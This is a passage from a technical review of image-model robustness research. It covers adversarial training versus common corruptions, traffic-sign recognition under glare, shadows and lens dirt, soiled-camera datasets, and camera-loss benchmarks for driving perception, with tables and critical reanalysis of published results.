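Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) conclude in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two are independent. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to sort ImageNet photographs into five groups: birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. During adversarial training, they randomly varied the attack budget between about 1/255 and 13/255.

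They then tested the networks on ten ordinary changes and divided the accuracy on altered images by the accuracy on clear ones. A score of 1 means the change did no harm, and a network that is less accurate on all images doesn't score lower for that reason. The table compares the normally trained network with one trained against PGD, a standard attack that alters an image in repeated small steps along the gradient.

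| Change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Small square masks | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Shifted position | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Average of all ten changes | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Adversarial training produces large gains on noise and blur, which cancel out losses on brightness, contrast and position. Three other versions of the network, trained against other attacks, show the same pattern, with averages of 0.84 or 0.85. Calling the two kinds of robustness "independent" is therefore misleading, because if they were, adversarial training should leave each row about the same.

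The average also depends on which changes Laugros and colleagues chose to include. They began with three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, as in ImageNet-C, but kept only one noise and one blur because training on one kind also protected against the others. If they had kept all seven, and the five they dropped had behaved like the two they kept, the average would have risen from 0.83 to 0.88, and adversarial training would have looked helpful.

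### The case for a smaller budget

Kireev and colleagues argue that earlier researchers used budgets that were too large. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a range of budgets and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 74.6%. Adversarial training with the usual budget of 8/255 gave 73.8%, which on its own would suggest that adversarial training doesn't help. With a budget of 1/255 the average rose to 82.7%, and with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 it rose to 83.4%. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image, shifts each colour value by less than half a step on the 0–255 scale.

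This gain came with a loss of only 1.5 points on clear photographs, and a larger network improved by about 10 points. The adversarially trained network's confidence also matched its accuracy on corrupted images more closely, with the average gap falling from 16.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Kireev and colleagues chose their budgets using the test corruptions, which could exaggerate the gain, but choosing with four other corruptions gave the same budgets on CIFAR-10.

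Adding the paper's own variant of adversarial training, which perturbs the network's internal features as well as the image, raised AugMix's result from 86.6% to 88.5%. So a well-chosen budget does raise the average on this benchmark.

The gain nearly disappears on larger photographs. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training with the best Euclidean budget raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 48.4%. Even on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy does not improve for fog or contrast.

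| Corruption | No attacks | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

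At the best budget, the three noise corruptions account for about two-thirds of the net gain. Average accuracy on brightness, fog and contrast, the corruptions closest to a change in lighting or weather, falls from 86.1% to 77.7%. Accuracy on fog and contrast drops with each increase in the budget, and is already lower at 0.01. If a developer of a driving system picked the budget with the best average accuracy, the network would make nearly twice as many errors in simulated fog.

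The brightness figures fit the frequency explanation poorly. A uniform brightness shift is the same across the whole image, so it has the lowest possible frequency, and Kireev and colleagues measured similar Euclidean sizes for the brightness and fog corruptions. Yet training with the best budget lowered the network's score by 1.3 points on brightness and 11 points on fog, possibly because fog and low contrast, unlike a brightness shift, shrink the differences between neighbouring surfaces. A network that has learned to ignore small differences might then miss those between surfaces.

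Kireev and colleagues also tested AdvProp, which avoided nearly all of the harm in fog. It trains on clear and attacked images together but keeps separate internal scaling for each kind, and uses only the clear-image scaling after training. Its accuracy averaged 82.9% over all corruptions and was 88.2% in fog, where it almost matched ordinary training. It still lost almost 8 points on contrast.

Other training methods don't use attacks. Yin and colleagues trained a network with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image changes, after removing its brightness and contrast changes. Accuracy rose from 90.0% to 94.6% in fog and from 82.3% to 95.3% under changed contrast. Average accuracy over all 15 corruptions was 86.1%, 5 points higher than with their adversarial training.

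### Fog and snow chosen to cause errors

A pixel-level attack changes the image differently from preset fog and also searches for the worst case, so comparing the two mixes both effects. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) separates them by turning weather into an attack. Its fog attack uses the gradient to adjust the random numbers that generate the cloud pattern, and its snow attack adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes. Light snow optimised by the attack caused more errors than heavy random snow.

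They adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it on six attacks not used in training, including fog and snow. A network's score for an attack is its accuracy summed over six attack strengths, as a percentage of the same sum for the best accuracies achieved by training against that attack. Ordinary training averaged 14.0 over the six attacks. Training against pixel changes of limited Euclidean size raised the average to 50.7 and helped substantially against every attack except fog. Networks can learn to resist fog, however, since those trained against the fog attack still classified 65% of images correctly at its highest strength.

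When training limited how much the attack could change any one pixel value, raising that limit from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the score against the training attack from 72 to 89. The average score against the six unfamiliar attacks fell from 42 to 38. A comparison using only the pixel-level attack would therefore rank these two networks in the wrong order for the other attacks. This is good evidence that a pixel-level test can miss a loss of robustness, although the six attacks are computed patterns that only loosely resemble weather.

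### Large pretrained models and blocked views

In the 2023 version of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues tested newer models on eight attacks. Their main score leaves out fog but includes snow and Kaleidoscope, an attack that lays coloured polygons over the picture and adjusts their colours and edges. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Only the models with a budget in their name had adversarial training.

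| Model | Clear images | Pixel-level attack, 4/255 | Snow | Polygons | Average of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, budget 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, budget 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 30.2 | 2.5 | 22.3 |
| ViT-base, budget 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 27.1 | 8.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 16.1 | 19.2 |
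| DINOv2, large version | 86.1 | 15.3 | 14.2 | 46.2 | 27.7 |

These larger models show the same split between kinds of change. The adversarially trained ones did best against snow, which consists of small bright specks. They did badly against polygons, which cover larger areas, while DINOv2, which had no adversarial training, got almost half the images right. Resistance to pixel-level attacks also did not predict the overall result. ConvNeXt-V2-large got no images right under such an attack, but its average score was nearly twice that of the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

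Only the ResNet-50 rows compare the same network with and without adversarial training. The other models also differ in size, design and training data, so DINOv2's advantage over the adversarially trained models could have several causes. DINOv2's score under pixel-level attack is also uncertain, because Kaufmann and colleagues give 15.3% in one place and 27.7% in another. All the models are image classifiers, so the results may not carry over to vision-language models.

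The polygon results are also some of the better evidence on blocked views, although an attacker chooses the polygons' colours to cause errors, unlike the colours of real dirt. In the test by Laugros and colleagues, square masks covering 5% to 15% of the image size made almost no difference. Networks trained against the four attacks scored between 0.93 and 0.95, and the ordinary network scored 0.95. Because the masks did the ordinary network so little harm, the test left almost no room for improvement, and it can't show what would happen if mud hid half the view.

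Kireev and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult real photographs, some with unusual backgrounds or objects blocking the view. Accuracy was 5.9% with ordinary training and 5.0% or 5.5% with adversarial training, depending on the norm. Adversarial training showed no benefit on this set, but the set mixes several kinds of difficulty, so the result is only weak evidence about blocked views in particular.

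### Training on visible changes does not stop attacks

Laugros and colleagues tested the reverse case by training a network on all ten of their ordinary changes, including brightness, contrast and square masks, and then subjecting it to pixel-level attacks. The training raised its average score on the ordinary changes from 0.85 to 0.97. Under a PGD attack with access to the network's internals, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network and 0.42 for the network trained against that attack. The extra training also didn't help against attacks computed on a different network, which are weaker.

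CutMix, which pastes part of one training photograph over another, also gives little protection against pixel-level attacks. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on clear images from 76.1% to 78.6%, but its accuracy was 0.5% under a pixel-level attack with a budget of 4/255.

AugMix does slightly better in Kang and colleagues' scores, raising ResNet-50 from 2.7 to 6.1 against pixel-level attacks. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 reached 82.6, on a network trained for only 100 classes. AugMix raised the score more against the fog attack, from 15.8 to 28.6, and against snow, from 11.9 to 24.7. Training a larger network on about a billion photographs had a similar effect, raising its score from 14.1 to 26.2 against fog but only from 2.5 to 3.0 against pixel-level attacks.

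## Traffic signs under dirty lenses, sun glare and shadows

Kang and colleagues used an attack to find the fog and snow most likely to cause errors. Traffic sign researchers have done the same with shadows and dots on the lens. Others have added dirt, darkness and overexposure to sign images at graded strengths, or filmed signs against a low sun. A sign's meaning doesn't change with the light, so the right answer is known as long as a person can still read the sign. This makes signs useful for comparing simulated conditions, real glare and deliberate interference.

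### Twelve conditions from an editing program

In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) collected more than two million images of 14 kinds of sign. Some show Belgian streets, filmed from a van with eight cameras on its roof, and the rest come from the game engine Unreal Engine 4. The researchers added the test conditions afterwards with Adobe After Effects, a video effects program, so the dirt on the lens is simulated even in the images of real streets. There are twelve conditions, each at five levels: darkening, overexposure, shadow, haze, a dirty lens, rain, snow, noise, two kinds of blur, loss of colour, and codec errors, which move parts of the picture out of place.

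Temel and colleagues trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 clear street images and tested them on 3,334 images for each condition and level. The most modern was a small convolutional network, far weaker than today's detectors. Codec errors reduced accuracy the most, by at least 30% for every classifier at the mildest level and 46% at the strongest. At severe levels, overexposure and both kinds of blur reduced accuracy by at least 27%. Darkening reduced it by a few percent at most, shadow had a slight effect, and adding more dirt to the lens did not always lower accuracy.

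These mild results don't show that darkness, shadow and dirt are harmless. Before classifying an image x, the programs divided its pixel values by the image's overall size, ‖x‖. If darkening multiplies every value by the same factor s, this division cancels it:

(s·x) / ‖s·x‖ = x / ‖x‖

The classifier then receives almost the same numbers as before. Temel and colleagues attribute the small loss to this normalization. Real darkness also brings noise, which division can't remove, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on signs at night. Normalization also can't restore pixels that overexposure has saturated.

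The dirty-lens score is low for another reason. The researchers laid dirt over the whole video frame and then cut out the signs, so many test images contained little or no dirt. If dirt covered one sign in ten, the classifier could misread every covered sign and average accuracy would still fall by no more than ten points. Dirt on a car's lens also stays in one part of the view, so it may cover the signs on one side of the road for a whole journey.

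Temel and colleagues tested whether game-engine images can substitute for street images. They added 3,080 game-engine images, with the conditions already applied, to the training set and tested on street images again. Accuracy rose in 72 of 84 combinations of classifier and condition. The average gain was 2.4 points for shadow, 2.3 for the dirty lens and 0.8 for overexposure. Adding the same number of altered street images lowered accuracy by 0.45%.

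This doesn't show that game-engine images are better than photographs, because the game engine supplied 220 different pictures of each sign, while the altered street images came from only 20, all of which the classifiers had already seen in clear form. Accuracy also rose by 2.1 points under darkening, where the classifiers had lost little to begin with. They may therefore have learned more about signs in general from the extra pictures, and not much about darkness or dirt. The experiment doesn't show whether dirt reduces accuracy as much in game-engine scenes as on the street, because all the test images came from the street.

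### Signs filmed in sun glare

For *GLARE*, Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) recorded about 40 hours of video around Orlando, Florida, with three dashboard cameras to capture real sun glare. They kept only the stretches in which a sign and glare appeared together, 18 minutes and 11 seconds in total. From these they took every fifth frame, with at most 30 frames of any one sign per stretch. This produced 2,157 images covering 41 kinds of sign, with some signs only a few pixels wide.

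The glare takes four forms: a clear sun, a sun among bright clouds, clouds that hide the sun but still cause glare, and images washed out by the camera's settings. Gray and colleagues did not label the images by type because many fit more than one, so a tester can't tell which kind of glare does the most harm.

They then trained seven detectors, programs that find and name the signs in a whole picture. Each detector learned from LISA (an American collection of signs without strong glare), from GLARE, or from both. The table gives mean average precision on GLARE test images, averaged over sign types and over ten standards for how accurately the box must be placed.

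| Detector | Trained on LISA | Trained on GLARE | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 | 19.7 | 35.8 | 44.1 |
| Faster R-CNN with Swin | 20.6 | 45.2 | 48.7 |
| Deformable DETR | 24.1 | 40.8 | 46.8 |
| TOOD | 31.2 | 42.6 | 49.8 |
| YOLOv5 | 14.9 | 37.5 | 42.4 |
| YOLOX | 10.0 | 34.6 | 41.1 |
| YOLOv8 | 15.0 | 41.0 | 43.9 |
| Average | 19.4 | 39.6 | 45.3 |

(The paper's text gives the last average as 42.3, which doesn't match its own seven scores.)

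Training on glare images doubled the average score, and every detector did best when trained on both collections. Gray and colleagues conclude that glare noticeably impairs sign detection. That is very plausible, but their experiment can't establish it because it has no clear-weather control. The LISA images come from other cameras and roads, so a detector trained on them might do badly on Orlando dashcam video even without glare.

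The gain from GLARE training has the same problem, since the detector also learns from Orlando's signs and these three cameras, not only from glare. About half of the sign types appear in only one video, so for those types the training and test frames come from the same drive. The score gives every sign type equal weight, so these types could account for a large part of it. The LISA-trained detectors were also tested on a slightly different set of images, limited to sign types found in both collections. Most of the 40 hours of footage showed no glare, so the researchers could have run a better experiment by taking clear images of signs from the same cameras and comparing the scores.

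*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, found that the glare in these pictures lies mostly in the sky and not on the signs. It also points out that each image has only one labelled sign, although many show several. If a detector correctly finds an unlabelled sign, the scoring counts it as a false alarm, which lowers precision for every detector in the table.

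TOOD deserves a follow-up because it scored 31.2 with no glare in its training images, three times YOLOX's score. TOOD started from a pretrained network and the YOLO detectors from random weights, but this is unlikely to explain the gap. When Gray and colleagues started YOLOv8 from pretrained weights, its score after training on LISA fell from 15.0 to 12.6.

### Adding flare to clear photographs

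A tester who wants pictures of the same sign with and without glare has to simulate the glare. Lens flare is the photographers' term for all the effects a bright lamp or low sun has on a picture. One of these is veiling glare, the even haze described by Talvala and colleagues. Wu, He and colleagues (2020) divide lens flare by cause in *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal*. Dust and scratches scatter light into haze and streaks around the source, and reflections between the glass surfaces make bright discs and arcs elsewhere in the picture.

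For the scattering, Wu and colleagues draw random dots and lines on a model of the lens opening and calculate how light waves spread after passing through it. They repeat the calculation for 73 wavelengths to get the colours right. Reflections are much harder to compute. A lens with n glass elements has 2n surfaces, and light can bounce between any two of them, which gives n(2n − 1) possible paths, or 45 for a phone camera with five elements. The researchers therefore photographed real reflections instead, by turning a phone camera in front of a bright lamp in a dark room. They then undid the tone curve of clear photographs and added the flare:

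image with flare = clear image + flare + noise

Lamps at night produce different flare patterns from the sun. Dai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Flare7K*, took hundreds of night photographs with different cameras, sorted the flares into 25 scattering and 10 reflective types, and drew 7,000 artificial ones to match. Drawing flares is less closely based on physics than calculating the path of the light, but it covers more kinds of grease and scratches.

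Both groups built these images to train networks that remove flare, and tested the networks on simulated and real flare. If the simulation were perfect, the networks would do equally well on both. The table shows roughly how many times smaller the squared error became after flare removal, calculated from the published scores.

| Training images | Test images | Simulated flare | Real flare |
|---|---|---|---|
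| Wu and colleagues | Their own | 8.4 times | 5.0 times |
| Wu and colleagues | Dai and colleagues' night scenes | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Dai and colleagues | Dai and colleagues' night scenes | 4.3 times | 2.3 times |

Flare removal worked less well on real flare in every case. The night-scene results may exaggerate this gap, because Dai and colleagues made their real pairs by smearing a lens with fingers and a cloth and then wiping it. The "clean" picture therefore still contained a little flare and did not line up perfectly with the smeared one. The bottom two rows use the same network, so better-matched training images explain the difference between them. *Flare7K++* (2023) later added 962 real flares, on the grounds that artificial ones alone could not deal with the damage right around a lamp.

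Saturation limits every method of removing flare. Suppose a sign's white centre sends the camera 0.6 units of light, its red border sends 0.1, and the sensor can record at most 1. A flare of 0.3 raises these values to 0.9 and 0.4, and a program that knows the flare can subtract it exactly. A flare of 0.95 would raise them to 1.55 and 1.05, so the camera would store 1 for both. Subtracting the flare would then leave 0.05 in both places, and the border would not be visible. A network can fill in a likely sign, but the speed limit on it would be a guess. Wu and colleagues instead leave saturated areas out of the training score and paste the light source back into the finished picture.

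Saturation also makes flare harder to simulate. If the sun is in the clear photograph, its pixels are already at the maximum and the file doesn't record how much brighter the sun was, so the tester has to choose the strength of the flare. Wu and colleagues multiply each colour by a random number between 0 and 10. An overlay leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. When a driver faces a low sun, the front of the sign is usually in shade and the camera may shorten its exposure, so the sign gets darker while the haze over it gets brighter. Pasting flare onto a well-lit sign makes the task too easy in that respect.

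### Shadows that someone has searched for

In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a single shadow on a sign could make a classifier misread it. They simulated a triangular shadow and used a program to search for a position that caused a misreading, using only the classifier's confidence scores. In a sample of shadow photographs, shaded areas had on average 0.43 times the lightness of lit ones. By the standard formula for lightness, a white surface in such a shadow gets about 13% of the light it would get when lit, which is reasonable for a spot lit only by the sky.

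At that strength, the search found a misleading shadow for 98.2% of the test images from LISA and 90.5% of those from GTSRB, a German collection. Without added shadows, the same classifiers were correct about 99% of the time. A weaker shadow, which reduced lightness to 0.7 of its normal value, still misled them on 73% of the LISA images and 67% of the GTSRB images. At that setting, a white surface keeps about 41% of its normal light.

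The researchers also cast real shadows. They filmed a 25 mph sign outdoors while moving towards it, and the classifier misread all 220 frames, nearly always as 35 mph. Indoors, with a flashlight, it misread 95% to 100% of the frames for each of four signs. A person had marked the sign in every outdoor frame, so the outdoor experiment did not test whether a system could find the sign.

Trees and lamp posts cast shadows on signs in arbitrary positions. Zhong and colleagues don't report how often shadows in random positions cause errors, but two of their other results suggest that they do so much less often than shadows positioned by a search. A successful search tried an average of 91 shadows for a LISA image and 127 for a GTSRB image. If a third of all positions misled the classifier, most searches would have ended within a few tries, although a small number of very long searches could also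 raise the average. The researchers also simulated a shadow moving with the sun for ten minutes on eight German signs. The misreadings lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes, and the shadow caused no errors for the rest of the time.

This shows how an average can hide a weakness. Suppose that, for every sign, 1% of possible shadows mislead a classifier. Testing one random shadow per sign gives 99% accuracy, while searching for a misleading shadow on each sign brings accuracy down to zero. The random test estimates how often a shadow in a random position causes an error, and the search shows that anyone who looks for an error can find one. CURE-TSR's shadow test puts the same sort of vertical bands over every picture, without searching for misleading ones, and accuracy fell only slightly. The classifiers differ too much for a direct comparison, but the two studies don't contradict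 each other.

For accidental shadows the average is more relevant, but the errors may not be spread evenly over all signs and drivers. The shadow of a fixed post crosses a sign at nearly the same time on successive sunny days. If it falls where it causes a misreading, every car with that classifier may misread the sign during the same few minutes. Natural shadows are often softer than the simulated triangles, whose sharp edges may make them more harmful than the shadow of a distant tree. The sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, which blurs the edge of a shadow by about 1 cm if the object is 1 m from the sign and by about 9 cm if it is 10 m away.

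### Defences against shadows

The obvious defence is to train the model on images with shadows. Running the full search for every training image would have taken too long, so Zhong and colleagues added a random shadow to each image in every round of training.

| Classifier | Clear images read correctly | Images for which the search failed |
|---|---|---|
| LISA, ordinary training | 99.6% | 1.7% |
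| LISA, random shadows | 99.6% | 40.9% |
| GTSRB, ordinary training | 99.0% | 9.5% |
| GTSRB, random shadows | 98.9% | 25.6% |

Training on random shadows barely reduced accuracy on clear images, and it raised the average number of tries the search needed on LISA from 91 to 850. The search still found a shadow that misled the model for 59% of the LISA images and 74% of the German ones. This training therefore gives limited protection against the worst shadow, much as Laugros and colleagues found that training on ordinary changes did not stop pixel-level attacks.

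Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, call this protection rather low and instead add two simplified versions of the picture to the input. One marks edges, and the other turns each pixel black or white by comparing it with its surroundings. Inside a shadow the surroundings are also dark, so the sign's lettering should look much as it does in sunlight, although the edge of the shadow remains visible. They report that the method is robust to shadow attacks.

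*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses written descriptions of signs to help train ordinary image classifiers. A ResNet-18 trained on GTSRB without the descriptions correctly classified 96.0% of clear signs and 61.4% of shadowed ones. Adding the descriptions raised its accuracy on shadowed signs by 12.5 points. The gain was smaller for newer designs, at 8.2 points for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and 3.3 for Swin-T. Replacing the descriptions with irrelevant text lowered accuracy under shadow by 6.4 points, so the improvement depends on the content of the text and not merely on the extra training term.

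The starting figure of 61.4% is far above the 9.5% of images for which the search by Zhong and colleagues found no misleading shadow. The networks differ, and the newer test may use a fixed set of shadowed images, whereas the older one ran a new search against each classifier. If so, part of the gain could disappear under a new search against the improved network. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) extends the search to Street View photographs of signs, which would test such defences on more varied images.

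### Dots on the lens

A mark on the lens affects every sign the camera sees, rather than just one as a shadow might. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) put a transparent sticker with a few small coloured dots over a camera lens. Their work also helps check how dirt on a lens appears in an image. The printed dots were solid but appeared as soft, translucent blurs. Below a certain size, smaller dots produced fainter blurs of the same width, as expected for something so far out of focus.

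Li and colleagues describe a blur as

new pixel = (1 − α) × old pixel + α × dot colour

where α is largest at the centre of the blur and fades towards the edge. This is the dirty-lens equation again, but with a fixed amount of stray light. The researchers photographed scenes with and without printed dots, fitted the formula to the results, and restricted their search to dots that a printer and a lens can actually produce.

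With no physical limits on the dots, the search found a pattern that made a ResNet-50 label 83% of ImageNet's street signs as projectors. With six printable dots, it produced the intended wrong answer 33% of the time, averaged over 50 wrong answers. This is good evidence that a test that ignores optics can greatly overstate how easily lens dirt causes a particular error. The six dots still cut accuracy on street signs from 64% to 18%.

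Li and colleagues put real stickers on a camera and filmed 1,000 frames of a stop sign with each of two stickers. With the first, the classifier gave the intended wrong answer, "guitar pick", in 605 frames and recognised a street sign in 194. With the second, it gave the intended wrong answer, "envelope", in 525 frames and recognised a street sign in 222. Random dirt would hardly make a classifier choose "guitar pick" so often, so the positions and colours of the dots on the stickers must have caused most of these errors.

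The videos lack two controls, the same sign filmed through a clean lens and through randomly placed dots. Without the second, we cannot tell how much worse these dots are than ordinary specks. The classifier was also a general one with a thousand object categories, and a dedicated sign classifier would not have "guitar pick" as a possible label. Li and colleagues did not test any defences.

*The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2020) tested a coloured patch on the camera lens against object detectors used in self-driving research. The patch hid 42% of stop signs from the detectors, which still found nearly 80% of other objects. Such a lens would probably pass a check that only tests whether the camera's view is blocked. Ordinary mud doesn't selectively hide stop signs, but the result shows that an overall detection score can stay fairly high while the detector misses many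 objects of one important kind.

### Newer detectors and commercial cars

Most recent sign detectors adapt the YOLO family, according to *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025), which reviews several built for poor visibility. Some brighten or clean the image before detecting signs. Another adjusts its processing to fog, blur or low light, and another combines several frames so that a sign hidden in one can be read in another. Brightening can help with a dark sign but can't recover detail in a saturated one. Combining frames helps when the obstruction moves relative to the sign, as a passing truck does, but helps less when the car drives towards the sun and every frame has the same glare.

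*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that high accuracy on benchmarks may not carry over to real driving. It introduces TS-1M, a larger and more varied dataset with separate tests for particular difficulties such as rare signs, and includes a case study on the road. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests vision-language models on 30 British signs with between 10% and 100% of the sign visible. It hides the sign either from the bottom up or in random blocks. The first method leaves text near the top readable until only about 30% of the sign remains, while random blocks can cover any part of the sign. Two signs with the same share hidden can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, so severity levels based on area alone are a poor guide to how hard a sign is to read.

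Commercial cars add other processing to the detector, and tests on them have produced mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that specially printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. The tests did not involve shadows, glare or dirt. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks, including ones that hide or fake a sign, on several commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but overall success was much lower than research on academic models had suggested.

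The paper's proposed explanation is "spatial memorization", which apparently means that the car stores a sign and its position after detecting it once. Suppose a detector misses a sign in 95% of frames and the misses are independent. Over 60 frames, or two seconds of video, it has a 95% chance of detecting the sign at least once, which may be enough. An attack that succeeds in most frames can therefore still fail against the whole system. The same memory should help with a brief flash of sun or a shadow that misleads the detector from only a few distances. It offers much less protection against a low sun straight ahead or dirt on the lens, because the misses are no longer independent and the car may never get a clear frame.

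## Cars with dirty or missing cameras

A car must detect dirt on a lens before it can respond by slowing down, washing the lens or relying on its other sensors. Degradation detection is a system's ability to detect when its cameras' images are no longer good enough. To test it, researchers need pictures taken through dirty lenses, with labels that mark the dirt. To test how well a car copes with its remaining views, they also need labels for the traffic that the dirt hides. Few recordings have both kinds of label.

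### Real dirt with doubtful labels

According to *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025), the car-parts supplier Valeo published the first dataset of images from soiled car cameras as part of its WoodScape collection. Valeo had 76,448 labelled images and made 5,000 of them public. The labels divide each image into clear, transparent, semi-transparent and opaque regions. Background colours show through a blur in both transparent and semi-transparent regions, which differ in whether a person can recognise an object there. Of all pixels, 39% are clear and 30% are opaque.

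These classes describe how much a person can see through the dirt, not how much light it lets through, so the same film of dust may fall into a different class when the sunlight changes.

Valeo's first detector, SoilingNet, assigns one of three classes to each tile of 64×64 pixels, an area large enough to contain a whole distant pedestrian. A later version, TiledSoilingNet, uses tiles of 4×4 pixels and all four classes.

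Beránek and colleagues found data leakage between Valeo's public training and test images. The cameras recorded runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and Valeo's division into 4,000 training and 1,000 test images puts frames from the same run in both sets. A network is therefore tested on the same scenes, seen through the same dirt, as in training. If Valeo divided the frames at random, more than 99.9% of test images would have a near-copy in the training set, and a network could score well by memorizing where the dirt was.

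Many labels were also poor. In 685 images they were clearly wrong, for example because the marked area was cut off. Another 519 images had ambiguous labels, and 1,375 had inconsistent ones, with the same scene marked transparent in one image and semi-transparent in another. The paper's pixel totals imply that these counts refer to about 3,830 training images. If so, only about 1,250, or a third, had none of the three problems.

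Scores from the original split are therefore probably too high, but we don't know by how much. Finding out would require training the same network on the old split and on a clean one. Beránek and colleagues made a clean split, which keeps each run of frames together, but trained only on that. Nine networks that classify every pixel separately scored between 91.2% and 94.0%, compared with Valeo's published 87.4% for TiledSoilingNet. Beránek and colleagues conclude that classifying pixels works better than classifying tiles. The comparison is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because Valeo used its full private collection and they had only the public images.

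The new scores also have problems, because the 497 test images come from only 60 to 70 scenes and their labels are uncorrected. Removing bad labels from the training set made little difference until the strictest selection, which lowered accuracy for most networks. Beránek and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of images left. Another possible reason is that a network trained on consistent labels loses points whenever it disagrees with inconsistent test labels. Even a true accuracy of 94% would allow a serious error, since a detector could reach it while missing a splash of mud that covers 6% of every picture.

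### Adding dirt to clean recordings

WoodScape's soiling labels mark the dirt but not the traffic behind it. The easiest way to get labels for both is to add dirt to a clean, labelled recording. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, did this to create Occluded nuScenes. They started from nuScenes, a widely used set of city recordings from a car with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

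The last column of the table shows how much each of the four kinds of camera degradation lowers structural similarity. This measure compares the contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical.

| Degradation | Method | Fall in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt, three levels | Random patches placed with a 10×10 grid | 0.43, 0.73, 0.88 |
| Water blur, three levels | Blur in one direction, then a layer of droplets | 0.28, 0.29, 0.45 |
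| Scratches | Pictures of scratches laid over the image | 0.34 |
| WoodScape patterns | Blur within the outlines of real dirt | 0.07 |

For the dirt, the program divides the image into 100 cells, each 160×90 pixels on a full-size nuScenes picture, and puts patches at random places within each cell. It combines three layers of patches, each with its own random size, angle and position:

new value = old value + α · (M₀ + M₁ + M₂), clipped to the range 0 to 255

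M₀, M₁ and M₂ are the layers, and α is their opacity. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.3 and changing the density of the patches gives light, moderate and heavy dirt. The patches are also stronger over bright parts of the scene, where real dirt is more noticeable.

Real dirt lets through only a fraction of the light from the scene and adds some stray light, whereas this formula only adds to or subtracts from the stored values. The adjustment for brightness partly makes up for this, because a patch that always subtracts a fixed share of the value behind it is in effect multiplying that value by a fraction. The grid is less realistic, because it spreads dirt over the whole picture, while a splash of mud may cover only one corner. A model might perform well with one of these patterns and badly with the other.

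The WoodScape patterns have the opposite weakness. Their outlines come from real soiled lenses, but the program only blurs the scene inside them, so the simulated dirt doesn't block or add light. This may explain why the patterns change the images so little.

The severity levels are not comparable between degradations. Moderate dirt changes the picture much more than the strongest water blur does, and the first two levels of water blur are almost the same. A result at "level 2" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also names the degradation.

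Kumar and colleagues mainly supply data, but they also report one result for each of three models. The score for SimpleBEV, which marks the areas that vehicles occupy, fell from 47.4 to 34.3. The score for BEVCar, which maps the road and its surroundings from cameras and radar, fell from 70.9 to 60.1. The score for BEVFusion, which finds objects using cameras and lidar, fell from 56.6 to 48.6. The researchers don't say which degradation or severity level produced these figures, so the figures show only that the altered data can reduce accuracy. The tasks and scoring methods also differ, so the results can't show which model copes best.

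The labels stay the same however much dirt the program adds. This makes scoring easy, but a camera-only model will lose points for missing a car that no camera shows. At the heaviest level, where similarity falls by 0.88, part of the measured drop in score may be unavoidable.

### Losing whole cameras

A car may lose a camera's view completely if a connector fails or mud covers the entire lens. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *RoboBEV* on detectors that merge the images from all six nuScenes cameras into a single overhead map. They applied eight corruptions, each at three severity levels, to nuScenes' validation images.

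Two of the corruptions remove images completely. Camera Crash switches off two, four or five of the six cameras, and the same cameras stay off over time. Frame Lost drops each camera's image at each moment with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6. Averaged over the three levels, both remove 61% of the images. But at the strongest level of Frame Lost, all six images disappear together about a third of the time, while Camera Crash always leaves at least one camera working.

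The resilience rate for corruption i is the share of its normal score that a detector keeps, averaged over the three levels:

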